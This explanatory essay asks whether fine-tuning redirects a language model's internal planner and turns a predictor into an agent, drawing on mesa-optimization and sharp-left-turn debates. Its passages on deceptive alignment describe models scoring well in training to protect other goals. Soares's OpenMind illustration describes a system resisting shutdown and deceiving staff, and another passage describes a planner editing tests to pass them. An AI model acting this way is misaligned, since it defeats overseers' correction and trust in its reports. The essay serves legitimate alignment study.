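# Does fine-tuning turn a predictive model into an agent by redirecting its internal search?

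## What do pretraining, outcome reward and internal search mean?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Developers now build these models in two main stages, first training the network to predict an enormous body of existing text. They then train it further, or fine-tune it, often using a score for how well it does at tasks such as solving a maths problem or repairing a program. After fine-tuning, the model often behaves like an agent, using tools to work through a task over many steps. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about what fine-tuning changes inside the network.

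*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of six language models that makes the terms of that dispute easier to follow. The team released the finished models, hundreds of intermediate versions, the training data and the code, so outsiders can see what went into each stage. The largest model has about 379 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes.

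### Predicting the next token

The first stage is called pretraining. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the large K2-Horizon model has a vocabulary of about 250,000 of them. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The ambulance arrived at the", it might give "scene" a probability of 0.5 and "zoo" a probability of 0.001. The training program then checks which token really came next and computes a penalty, the loss:

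$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the next token is "scene" and 6.9 if it is "zoo". Training averages the loss over every position in the text. Overconfidence raises this average. If "scene" follows that phrase 60 per cent of the time, the average loss there is lowest when the network gives "scene" a probability of 0.6.

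The large K2-Horizon model was first trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, which took most of the computing power that went into the model. In a "mid-training" stage, the team then trained it with the same loss on about 1.9 trillion tokens, chosen more carefully and including records of AI agents carrying out tasks. So modern predictors now learn to predict both human writing and a good deal of machine-generated text, some of it produced by systems that were already acting as agents.

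Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. The training program takes a small batch of text and calculates, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. It then changes all the weights by a tiny amount, in the combination that lowers the loss fastest, and moves on to the next batch.

Each training step uses only the slope at the network's current weights, so it has no information about much better weights that may exist far away. Training can therefore miss an excellent algorithm if every path to it leads through worse ones, which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call the problem of reachability in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Improvement along the path needs to be only roughly steady, because training can get past some dips in performance.

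Fine-tuning uses the same kind of small steps but starts from the pretrained weights. Hewitt and Ma, in *Finetuning*, a set of Columbia University lecture notes, point out that the value of starting there is a little puzzling, because a large network that starts from random weights can usually fit the fine-tuning examples almost perfectly too. The two networks differ on new questions. Suppose both train on questions about where universities are, including one whose answer is that the University of Pennsylvania is in Philadelphia. Asked about Pennsylvania State University, the network that started from random weights may well answer "Philadelphia" because the names are similar. The pretrained network is more likely to answer correctly with State College, which it learned from web text during pretraining. Small steps mostly leave such knowledge in place and adjust how the model uses it.

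### Reward for outcomes

Some fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss and applies it to demonstrations of good work. Reinforcement learning on outcome reward uses no demonstrations. The model makes a complete attempt at a task, a program called a verifier scores the result, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually bare version. The Chinese company took a pretrained model, skipped the demonstrations and went straight to reinforcement learning. For each question the model produced 16 answers. Simple rules checked whether the final answer was correct, or whether a program passed its tests, and a second reward covered formatting. The training program then compared each answer's reward $r$ with the rewards of its group:

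$$A = \frac{r - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, then, ignoring the formatting reward, each correct answer gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Gradient descent makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every value is zero and the answers provide no training signal. The method therefore depends on a starting model that sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek's starting model averaged 15.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and reached 77.9 per cent during training.

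The score is also coarse. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes the basic method, which applies a single score for the whole attempt to every token in it. An unnecessary step in a correct attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Over many attempts, this effect should tend to cancel out, because unnecessary steps also appear in failed attempts. DeepSeek did not constrain the content of the reasoning, and the model's written reasoning grew much longer during training, with more checking of earlier steps and more exploration of alternatives.

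K2-Horizon's developers used the same idea on tasks that involve acting. They made five copies of the large model and trained each in one area, such as search, tool use or scientific reasoning. The copies worked in a software sandbox, with a search engine or with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcomes. The developers then merged the five sets of weights into one model and finished by training it on demonstrations.

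In pretraining, the text is already fixed, so the network's guess at one token doesn't affect which token it must predict next. When a model is trained with outcome reward, each token it produces while attempting a task becomes part of the situation it faces next, so opening the wrong file early on can ruin the rest of the attempt and lower the final score.

### Search and heuristics

Search is computation that generates candidate plans, evaluates them against some standard and selects one. For example, a route-finding program uses a map to generate possible routes to a destination, adds up the length of each and picks the shortest. When a trained network searches within its own computation, this is called internal search. The mechanism that carries out the search is the planner, and the standard it applies is the planner's target. In the route-finding example, the target is a short route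 to a particular address.

A driver who has made the same trip every day for years has memorised the turns, such as left at the bakery and right after the bridge. Each memorised turn is a heuristic, a learned rule that links a situation to an action without comparing plans. On an ordinary morning the driver and the program take the same streets, so nobody watching the car could tell which was choosing the route. If the bridge closes, the program removes it from the map and compares the remaining routes, but the driver has no rule for what to do.

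Whether search is better than stored rules depends on the task. Hubinger and colleagues note that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so search would add nothing. For a long, complicated maze, a list of every turn takes a lot of space to store and solves only that maze, whereas a general path-finding procedure is short and solves any maze. However, search has to be repeated each time, while using a memorised turn takes almost no computation.

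Much real decision-making falls between search and heuristics. The essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives the example of a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who can't compare lines of play and relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower comparison. Even with more time, a strong player examines only the few moves that experience suggests. The essay predicts that neural networks will also be a messy collection of heuristics with some elements of search.

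The two are also hard to tell apart from the outside. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built something close to the memorising driver. They trained networks to predict the next turn in taxi journeys through Manhattan, without giving them a map. The networks' turns were legal nearly 100 per cent of the time, and their routes were often the shortest available. When the researchers forced detours, performance broke down. The street map they reconstructed from the networks' outputs contained impossible streets, some of them passing over others. They concluded that the networks had not learned anything close to the true map.

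Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined one of these networks and found a very accurate internal map, from which they could read exactly which turns were legal at 99.4 per cent of intersections. They also found an internal signal for the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass. When they removed it, the network's routes still used legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations. The failures came from overlap between the network's representations of different intersections, which sometimes caused it to lose track of its location. The network therefore had far more than a list of turns. But heading towards a destination does not require comparing whole routes either, so it would be wrong on this evidence to call the network a route-finder.

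### One pass or many

Search could happen in two places in a language model. The first is a single forward pass, in which the input goes through the network's layers once to produce probabilities for the next token. The large K2-Horizon model has 61 layers, and each works on what the previous ones produced, so any search within the pass has to fit into 61 steps. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that this leaves little room for textbook search algorithms, which repeat one operation many times, and that a network would usually get more out of the same layers by using heuristics.

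Written reasoning removes that limit. The model adds a token to the text and runs again on the longer text, so it can write down a candidate plan, list its problems and try another. A thousand tokens of reasoning amount to 61,000 layer steps in a 61-layer model, and the text stores intermediate results. DeepSeek allowed its model up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and later 65,536. A model with little ability to search in one pass could still search quite well by writing out its reasoning.

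People can read a candidate plan in a model's written reasoning, although the text may not reflect everything that influenced the answer. A candidate plan inside a forward pass would exist only as a pattern of numbers, which researchers can find only with methods like those of Beckmann and colleagues. Outcome reward also affects written reasoning more directly. The reasoning is part of the attempt, so training directly raises the probability of whatever reasoning led to success. Training changes the computation within a forward pass only to the extent that doing so shifts the probabilities of the tokens in the attempt.

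### Predictors, optimizers and agents

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Gradient descent is one optimizer, since it searches for good weights, and the network it produces may be a second, searching for good plans.

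Whether a system searches internally depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its results. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but doesn't search for anything. Its designer did the searching beforehand.

The two objectives can also differ. Suppose a network learns to reach doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. A planner trying to reach the door and one trying to reach something red would earn the same scores throughout training. Their scores would differ only in a maze with a blue door and a red object somewhere else.

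The aims that appear in a pretrained predictor's output are usually attributed to whoever the model is predicting, not to the model itself. Given the first half of a general's memoirs, for example, it continues with plans for winning a war, and on this view the aim of winning is the general's. One reason for this view is that pretraining never favours a prediction for its effects on what happens next. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, call such a predictor myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best available prediction and would not give a poor one now to make later text easier to predict. They add that it would not try to take over the world's computers to improve its forecasts unless it was predicting an agent that would.

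The other reason is that the apparent aims change easily. A prompt conditions the predictor, meaning it narrows the predictor to one part of what it can predict. The same weights produce an argument for conviction when the prompt is a prosecutor's opening speech and an argument for acquittal when it is the defence's.

This describes an ideal predictor, and a low loss does not prove that a network is one. The same paper lists several other things that could predict well, including a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that cares about its long-run accuracy, and a deceptive agent that predicts well to serve some other goal. The paper describes present language models as plausibly predictors, but says that finding out how a model makes its predictions will require studying its internals directly.

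A world-directed agent, by contrast, chooses actions for their effects on the world and does so consistently across situations. Current commercial models can look like this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's page for its newest model, reports that the model can run loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents (copies or helpers that take on parts of the job). But a good enough predictor of a diligent engineer might do the same work with the same tools. To tell them apart, one would have to vary the situation and see whether the system's apparent aims persist, as an agent's should, or change with the person or character the text implies, as a predictor's should.

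## What is the argument, step by step?

A model could start out as a predictor and become a world-directed agent during fine-tuning. The fullest published account of how this might happen is in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, where Hubinger and colleagues propose getting useful work from predictors by carefully choosing what to condition them on. Their plan works only if the model is still a predictor when people use it, so they consider what could turn it into something else. They discuss this briefly and pass quickly over several steps that their conclusion depends on.

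### From predicting planners to planning

People wrote most of the text that models learn from, and people plan. In a business proposal or a letter asking a relative for a loan, the later sentences depend on what the writer is trying to achieve. To predict such text well, a network has to somehow work out what a person with that aim would do next. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a very capable predictor could not be a loose collection of heuristics, because "predicting agents like humans should require some degree of optimization". They restrict this claim to models that predict well enough to handle other intellectual tasks at human level or above, and they base it on reasoning about the prediction task, not on an experiment.

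The variety of people in the text matters too. A network that only had to imitate one person could have that person's aims built into everything it computes. But a predictor has to deal with generals, salespeople and fraudsters, sometimes in the same document. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an article on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that the machinery for being one person differs from the machinery for predicting many. One planner that accepts different targets would plausibly take up fewer weights than a separate planner for each kind of person.

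A predictor uses this planner only to predict. Pretraining favours myopic prediction, so Hubinger and colleagues count caring about the future as an extra step for gradient descent. But the model would already have the machinery for pursuing distant outcomes, because it has to predict humans, who pursue them. They conclude that "it might be relatively easy for gradient descent to repurpose the machinery", and that this could become especially likely with reinforcement learning.

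Repurposing would change where the planner gets its target and how its result is used. When the model continues a general's memoirs, the planner takes its target, winning the war, from the text. Its result might be an estimate that the general would cross the river at night, which makes some tokens more probable. After repurposing, the target would no longer depend on who the text is about, and the result would determine what the model itself does. The second change may be small for a language model, because its predictions and actions are both tokens. For example, the command an engineer would probably type to repair a program is often the command that repairs it.

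The paper's way of comparing predictors with agents also makes them look similar. It describes each model by what it tracks, which the authors call its "camera", and by how it turns its expectations about the camera into an output. A predictor might track the text that appears on certain websites and output whatever is most likely to appear next. An agent might track the number of paperclips in the world and choose the output that leads to the most paperclips. Both need much the same knowledge of the world, and the authors think their output procedures differ little in complexity. However, this only shows that the two have similar descriptions. Two programs can share very little code even if their specifications differ by only one line, and the same could be true of two networks and their weights.

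### The helpful agent

The paper's example is a model that developers fine-tune for helpfulness with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model based on people's judgements of its answers. At first, training just narrows the predictor until it predicts one particular, very helpful agent. Gradient descent then removes everything about that agent except "its core optimization process".

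When a user asks for a plan to move house on a small budget, a predictor has to infer what sort of assistant is replying, and what that assistant knows and wants. It then has to find a plan that the assistant would think good and predict how the assistant would word it, including any habits and mistakes. All of this is useful in pretraining, because the next document might be by a removal company, a teenager or a poet. During fine-tuning, the assistant is the same every time, so the network could store the assistant's wants in its weights instead of inferring them each time. It would then only have to do the planning for each request.

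Training won't necessarily remove these parts just because the network could do without them. If a part has no effect on the reward, gradient descent on that reward won't change it. The pressure has to come from cases where predicting a person lowers the reward. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the edited transcript of a talk, describes such a case. A model that has seen programmers make the same bug over and over will reproduce the bug, even if in some sense it can write the function correctly. If the reward depends on passing tests, the bug reduces it. A small change to the weights then earns more reward if it gives less influence to what this programmer would probably write and more to what would make the program work. After enough of these changes, the planner might be choosing the code without the network modeling a programmer at all.

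The model could also get rid of the bug by predicting what a more careful programmer would write. It would earn the same reward and still be a predictor, so the example describes one possible result of the pressure but doesn't establish that this result is the most likely.

### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Pretraining builds a general planner, meaning machinery that can plan towards many different targets.
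2. Training can change the planner's target separately, leaving the planner itself largely as it was.
3. Changing the target raises reward more cheaply than the alternatives, which include improving heuristics, predicting a more capable character and building a new planner.
4. The result is a coherent world-directed agent.

Each step of the argument relies on the premises behind the earlier steps and adds one more.

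| Step | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| The predictor contains a general planner | 1 |
| Fine-tuning could repoint that planner | 1 and 2 |
| Fine-tuning on reward does repoint it | 1, 2 and 3 |
| The predictor has become a world-directed agent | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that fine-tuning produces an agent by repointing the model's internal search at about 41 per cent. The chance that fine-tuning produces an agent at all is higher, because some routes don't need all four premises.

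### If a premise fails

Fine-tuning can redirect a general planner only if pretraining has built one. The network might instead predict people using many heuristics, or several narrow planners that each work in one area, such as chess or travel. Outcome reward could still improve the heuristics, redirect one of the narrow planners, or build a planner from nothing. In a 2026 discussion of what it calls the persona selection model, Anthropic points out that networks starting from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning, without any human games. So an agent might still appear, but training would have to build the planner as well as direct it, which would probably take much more reinforcement learning.

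Suppose instead that the planner exists but nothing can change its target without changing the rest of the planner. A network might plan a general's campaigns using thousands of learned links between military situations and the moves that help win. No single part of this network represents victory, so aiming it at a lasting peace would mean relearning most of the links. Fine-tuning could then only make the model rely more on planning that already had a suitable aim. That might be enough for many tasks, since the training text contains many examples of people pursuing relevant aims, such as getting a program to pass its tests.

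Even if training could repoint the planner, it might not, because some other change raises reward more easily. The persona selection model is one version of this possibility. Anthropic agrees that predicting many characters gives a model machinery that training can repurpose for chosen goals, and thinks training likely favours reusing it over learning agency from scratch. But under the persona selection model, training mostly determines which character the model simulates, and the goals in the model's behaviour belong to that character. The planner would still be there, so later training with different rewards might repoint it.

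The last possibility is that training redirects the planner without producing a coherent agent. The planner might run only during programming tasks and aim only at passing the current tests. Such a model would search for ways to get a real result, and might edit the tests if that were the easiest way to pass them, but it would have no aim that lasted from one task to the next.

This final premise also has support that doesn't depend on the other three. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argues that influencing the world over long periods, as a chief executive does, requires consistently pursuing long-term goals. Enough outcome reward on such tasks is therefore likely to create coherent agents, whether or not they reuse a planner from pretraining. However, Hubinger thought at the time that reinforcement learning was still largely just drawing out characters the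 pretrained model could already predict.

### Why the order of learning matters

Repointing is easy only because the network already contains a planner. Hubinger and colleagues therefore offer this account for high path dependence, in which the result of training depends strongly on the order in which the network learned things. If path dependence is low, training reaches much the same solution whatever the network learned earlier, so an existing planner gives no head start. The paper gives a separate account for that case, based on which solution is simplest.

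*How likely is deceptive alignment?* explains how to compare possible outcomes when path dependence is high, by counting the separate changes each outcome requires and estimating how much each change improves performance. The size of the improvement matters because gradient descent tends to follow the steepest path. A change that improves performance immediately has an advantage over one that helps only once several others are in place. If a general planner already exists and its target is easy to change, repointing it scores well on both measures. Building a new planner scores badly because a half-built one may earn no reward.

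The talk gives evidence for both high and low path dependence. Researchers who repeatedly fine-tuned the language model BERT on the same data got versions that sometimes generalised in completely different ways, which suggests high path dependence. In other experiments, networks learning arithmetic performed poorly for a long time and then settled on the exact algorithm, as if the early part of training hadn't mattered. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought real training could fall anywhere between the extremes.

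High path dependence, which the repointing story assumes, also helps a predictor stay a predictor, because the model keeps more of what it was before fine-tuning. In the paper's view, a fine-tuned model is substantially more likely to remain a predictor when path dependence is high than when it is low. Repointing is therefore an account of what could go wrong in the more favourable case, which makes it harder to read as a prediction.

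They also suggest ways to prevent it. Developers could mix ordinary pretraining into the fine-tuning, so that the network still needs its machinery for predicting poets and removal companies. Or they could subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the pretrained model:

$$\text{objective} = \text{average reward} - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{fine-tuned model} \,\|\, \text{pretrained model})$$

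The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities have moved from the pretrained model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the pretrained model writes a function correctly 60 per cent of the time and with a familiar bug 40 per cent of the time, and only the correct version earns a reward of 1. Raising the probability of the correct version to 99 per cent adds 0.39 to the average reward and produces a divergence of about 0.46. The change is worth making if $\beta$ is 0.1, because the penalty is only about 0.05, but not if $\beta$ is 1, because the penalty of about 0.46 is larger than the gain.

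The penalty depends only on the model's output probabilities, so a model that reached 99 per cent by predicting a more careful programmer would incur the same penalty as one that used a repointed planner. Mixing in pretraining has a similar gap, because a network could keep all its machinery for predicting ordinary text and use a repointed planner whenever the text looked like a task. Both methods probably make it harder for training to reduce the predictor to its planner, but neither prevents the planner from gaining a second use.

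### What the paper does not claim

Hubinger and colleagues think prediction is an unusually easy aim to instil, because nearly all the difficulty of predicting text lies in modelling the world, which any capable model has to do anyway. They do not argue that pretraining alone produces an agent. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger put the chance of catastrophic misalignment from pretraining alone at 1 to 5 per cent, down from an earlier 5 to 10 per cent.

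They say that fine-tuning could redirect a planner to a new target, not that it will. The opposite hypothesis is that the fine-tuned model is still a predictor, conditioned on something that earns high reward, and they call this "plausible, but uncertain". The new target need not be reward itself. It could be anything that led to high-scoring actions during training, such as pleasing the user or getting the program to work.

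Their main worry is a deceptive agent, one that performs well in training only because this serves some other goal. Besides meeting the four premises, such an agent would have to understand that it is in training and have a goal that good behaviour now could advance later. A planner that aims to give users what they ask for could meet all four premises and have no reason to deceive anyone.

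## How does the argument draw on the idea of a sharp left turn?

The sharp left turn is a forecast about advanced AI from *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of such systems. Soares expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to work far outside its training while its good behaviour does not. His forecast centres on the idea that a planner's skill and its target can vary separately, which is older than the worry about predictors. The repointing argument borrows part of his reasoning but describes a different event.

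### The attractor well

Soares forecasts that some team will eventually build a system that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology without being trained to perform its most impressive feats. Humans similarly reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. The system wouldn't have to redesign itself first, since humans are more capable than every other animal without being able to redesign their brains.

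He illustrates the danger with an invented company, OpenMind, which trains a system in many video games and simulations. The system learns to pursue goals that the staff give it in English. It also learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and it gives good answers to moral questions. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities increase rapidly, and it starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive the staff when that is useful.

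Soares explains the difference with an "attractor well". An attractor is a state that a process reaches from many starting points, as rain falling all over a valley ends up in the same river. Training on games, proofs or broken programs teaches many of the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so very different kinds of training lead into the same well. But the well has a "free parameter", which is whatever the system optimises for. For example, a system's skill at finding routes doesn't determine whether it helps a fire brigade or a gang of bank robbers, since both need a good map and a way to compare routes.

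Soares also thinks that falling into the well tends to break good habits learned earlier in training. For example, a system that plans well can work out that staying switched on helps with almost any aim. This gives it a reason to resist shutdown, which conflicts with its trained habit of accepting it.

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that Eliezer Yudkowsky first published in 2022, explains why systems are drawn toward general abilities but not toward the intended aims. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects them, which Yudkowsky describes as reality "hitting back". In the earlier example of mazes where every door is red, a planner with a wall in the wrong place on its map takes wrong turns and loses reward, but one that aims at red things instead of doors loses nothing. Yudkowsky adds that general intelligence is possible because a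 fairly simple structure underlies all effective thinking, and that alignment has no such simple core.

This is a difference of degree. A few mazes with blue doors would penalise the wrong target as surely as the wrong map, but almost any task penalises a wrong map, while only well-chosen tasks penalise that particular wrong target. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, gives the extreme example of developers who mean to train a model on weather records but use Spanish Wikipedia by mistake. They would still get a more knowledgeable model. It is hard to think of a mistake that would improve a model's values so reliably.

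### Three claims under one name

The sharp left turn combines three claims:

1. A system's capabilities generalise far, into many fields that its developers did not train it for.
2. Alignment methods that worked before this change fail during it.
3. People cannot prevent the change or align the system through it, because they don't notice in time or can't make progress fast enough.

Stronger versions of the idea add that abilities in different fields improve together, or that they improve suddenly. A sudden improvement could happen if a system got steadily better at many things while one missing skill limited all of them. That skill might be understanding its own situation, such as how its developers train it and where it is running, and using that understanding in its plans.

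Prompting shows on a small scale how this could happen. Adding a few worked examples to a prompt can bring out an ability that the model did not show without them. The weights stay the same, so the model must already have acquired the ability in pretraining. If a dangerous ability appeared this way, an alignment method that works by adjusting weights could not act on it as it appeared.

The repointing argument starts from a similar assumption, that pretraining leaves a planner in the network before the model has any aim of its own. Otherwise it assumes much less than the three claims do. Repointing could happen slowly, in a model that wasn't becoming more capable, while its developers watched and could still retrain it. Alignment methods could also work, because training might give the planner a good target.

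### Writing in a goal or pointing to a concept

Soares says little about how the free parameter gets its value. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, published three years earlier, Hubinger and colleagues described two ways training can give a planner the objective that developers reward. Training can write the objective into the network's weights, or it can make the planner's target "point to" a concept of that objective if the network's model of the world already contains one.

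Suppose developers reward a model for writing programs that satisfy customers. Training might write the goal into the weights as a description of a satisfying program, perhaps one that is short and runs fast. Or it might connect the planner to the model's existing concept of what a customer wants, which the model already needed to predict complaints and reviews. The two resulting models behave alike as long as customers resemble those in training. If a hospital then asks for a program that may be slow but must never lose a record, the first model still tries to make it fast, while the second tries to find out what the hospital wants.

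Pointing takes less space in the weights because the model can get the details from its surroundings, although working them out each time takes computation. The model also needs a concept to point to, and the paper treats this requirement as a serious obstacle. It considers a network that acquires some goal early on, while it is still learning what its developers reward. By the time the network understands the reward well enough for training to point to that concept, it may also have realised that scoring well protects its existing goal from change. It would then score well to protect that goal, and training would put little pressure on the goal to change.

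Large language models learn concepts of customers, promises and working programs in pretraining, before there is any reward. If the result is a predictor, it also has no lasting goal to protect. This makes it much easier to believe than it was in 2019 that training could connect a planner to a concept the network already has. But that concept could be an unsafe one, such as what a careless reviewer would approve, rather than what the training was meant to teach.

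### What the repointing argument adds

The argument takes from Soares and Yudkowsky the idea of a general engine that could serve almost any target. The 2019 paper adds a way for training to set that target without building much new machinery. The argument also makes a claim found in neither source, that once a planner and suitable concepts exist, connecting them is the easiest way for gradient descent to raise reward.

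The 2019 paper contains an early form of this claim. Because gradient descent favours changes that help immediately, components that depend on little else tend to develop first. Hubinger and colleagues argued from this that a network would probably aim at simple proxies for the reward before it aimed at the reward's actual target. A pretrained network that already has a planner and a concept has everything that a link between them depends on.

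Soares argues from attractors and evolution, and expects much of the change to happen outside gradient descent. In a follow-up essay, Soares imagines the researcher Vivek Hebbar objecting that each gradient step carries some information about both how to be effective and what the developers value. With a perfect measure of what they value, enough training should then produce both. Soares replies that many of a system's gains will come from outside gradient descent, and compares them to modern human abilities, many of which are stored in culture and textbooks rather than genes. Experiments on what fine-tuning does to a network's weights are direct evidence about repointing, but they therefore have much less bearing on Soares's forecast.

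"Free" can also mean two things here. Soares's argument requires that a capable system could be built with almost any aim. Repointing requires that a finished network can change its aim and keep its planner, which doesn't follow from the first claim. Similarly, a factory can build cars with the steering wheel on either side, even though moving the wheel in a finished car is a big job.

### The evolution analogy

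Soares's main evidence comes from human history. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an organism spreads its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Humans became far better planners than any other animal, yet hardly anyone plans to spread as many copies of their genes as possible. People enjoy sex and food for their own sake, and they invented contraception.

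Hubinger and colleagues suggest one reason why selection produced drives like these. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which is much more complicated than feeling pain. They also point out that early humans had no way of learning that DNA existed. In the paper's terms, selection had no concept of genetic fitness in their minds to point to, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what its developers want. Hubinger and colleagues offered evolution only as an evocative analogy and did not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

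Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the sudden rise of human abilities had a specific cause that AI development lacks. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost all of that learning disappears when they die. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times faster than it would through evolution.

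AI developers put most of their computing power into training the model itself, rather than running a learner for a billion steps, deleting it and then making one small adjustment to the next. A system therefore has no comparable reserve to unlock. In Pope's comparison, a company's cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps, and other car makers have nothing to learn from that.

Pope's other objection, which concerns values, is that contraception doesn't show how a trained system misbehaves when its surroundings change. Everyone learns from birth in the world they are born into, so Pope counts ancient and modern humans as separate training runs on different data. On this view, their different behaviour is not evidence of what one trained model will do when it meets new inputs.

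Pope still thought AI could advance very fast, either by contributing to AI research or by gathering its own training data. He expected alignment methods to keep working through most advances that came from AI contributing to research. His essay lists eight such methods and eleven recent technical advances, and he expected none of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the methods. His main exception was methods that depend on the details of a network's internal structure. He thought it riskier for AI to gather its own training data, because a model that shapes its own training data could drift away from human values.

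These objections seriously weaken evolution as a guide to how suddenly AI will improve. They barely affect the repointing argument, which concerns ordinary fine-tuning. Evolution is also a poor model of repointing, in which a language model would have a planner before it had a lasting aim. Our ancestors felt hunger and fear long before they could plan a harvest, so their growing ability to plan served aims they already had.

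### A designer in place of evolution

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) reviews the dispute and agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training for the comparison to teach us much. He replaces the comparison with a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs the human brain 100,000 years ago. Ev gives the brain a way of learning and some basic drives, such as a liking for sweet food. She tests her humans in the Africa of the time, where they reproduce well, and then leaves them alone until the present day.

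When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games and birth control. The design of the brain hasn't changed since she left, but humans have invented new options, and with these available, the drives that used to lead to many children now lead to other outcomes. Pope's point about separate training runs is a weaker objection to this story, because Byrnes has in mind AI systems that keep learning as they change the world around them.

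Byrnes traces the explosion in human capabilities to a loop in which people generate ideas, select the ones that make sense and build on them. In his view, Pope's essay deals with how ideas pass between people and leaves out selection and accumulation. An AI system that ran the whole loop by itself would keep putting itself in situations that nobody had tested. Byrnes thought the public models of the time did not run it to any significant degree. He is concerned with fields such as military strategy or running a business, where a system has to judge for itself whether an idea is good, unlike mathematics, where software can check a proof with certainty.

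Ev also never checked on her humans, whereas AI developers can examine a model's internals before release and supervise it afterwards. Byrnes agrees that this difference matters a lot. But he doubts that testing beforehand could give much confidence, because a system that keeps having new ideas will face choices that no test included.

### Does alignment generalise further than capabilities?

Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that capabilities generalise further than alignment. Beren Millidge argues the reverse in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), mainly on the grounds that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. For example, checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want well before they can get it. Byrnes summarises this side with the example of a person who has no idea how to make a super-plague but can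 still be against making one.

Some of Millidge's evidence comes from machine learning. Developers often train a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. This can be a very small addition to an existing language model, sometimes just one layer, so a model seems to need little extra structure to turn what it knows into judgements. People also write about values constantly, so Millidge thinks models learn them during pretraining with almost no extra effort. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can cautiously treat it as bad, but there is no similarly easy way to handle uncertainty about how to achieve something.

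All this makes it plausible that a pretrained network contains a good target, but it doesn't show that the planner will use it. Soares had already rejected good answers to moral questions as evidence of alignment, because a system can know what people value and still pursue something else. Millidge concedes that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent that acts partly on learned habits. He also accepts that a system optimising hard against a reward model may find outcomes that the reward model scores wrongly.

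If judgement takes as little machinery as Millidge's evidence suggests, attaching a new target to a planner could be easy, as the repointing argument requires. It would then be easy to attach a good target, but also many bad ones.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* responds to Millidge's side by comparing how a model corrects a false belief with how it treats an unintended desire. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that problems involving logarithms usually have answers starting with 2. When it uses the rule to design a bridge, the results don't fit together, and a capable model traces the error and stops trusting the rule. Suppose also that training meant to make the model kind has left it wanting people to depend on it. The model may notice this desire, but no calculation fails because of it, so whether the model tries to get rid of it depends on what else the model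 wants.

A model could want to have the values that its trainers intended. In the terms of the 2019 paper, its target would then point to a concept of those values, and it would have a reason to correct its other desires. The Goodfire essay argues that trainers would first have to instil that one desire cleanly enough for it to govern the rest. If they could, the difference between correcting abilities and correcting values would be much smaller, so much of the disagreement depends on how accurately training can set a single target.

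The essay also gives a reason to doubt that reward favours the intended target even during training. A model with something like human empathy might spend time considering whether solving millions of calculus problems is good, so training would favour a model that simply solved them. When training repoints the search, the target that raises reward fastest may therefore not be the one the developers intended, even if the network contains both.

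Byrnes also considers deliberate repointing, in which developers would find a concept the model had learned and make it the model's permanent goal. Ev tried nothing like this, so human history offers little evidence about whether such a goal would last. Byrnes leans towards pessimism because the goal would have to survive repeated waves of new ideas and options, including the model's reflections on itself, with nobody correcting the model.

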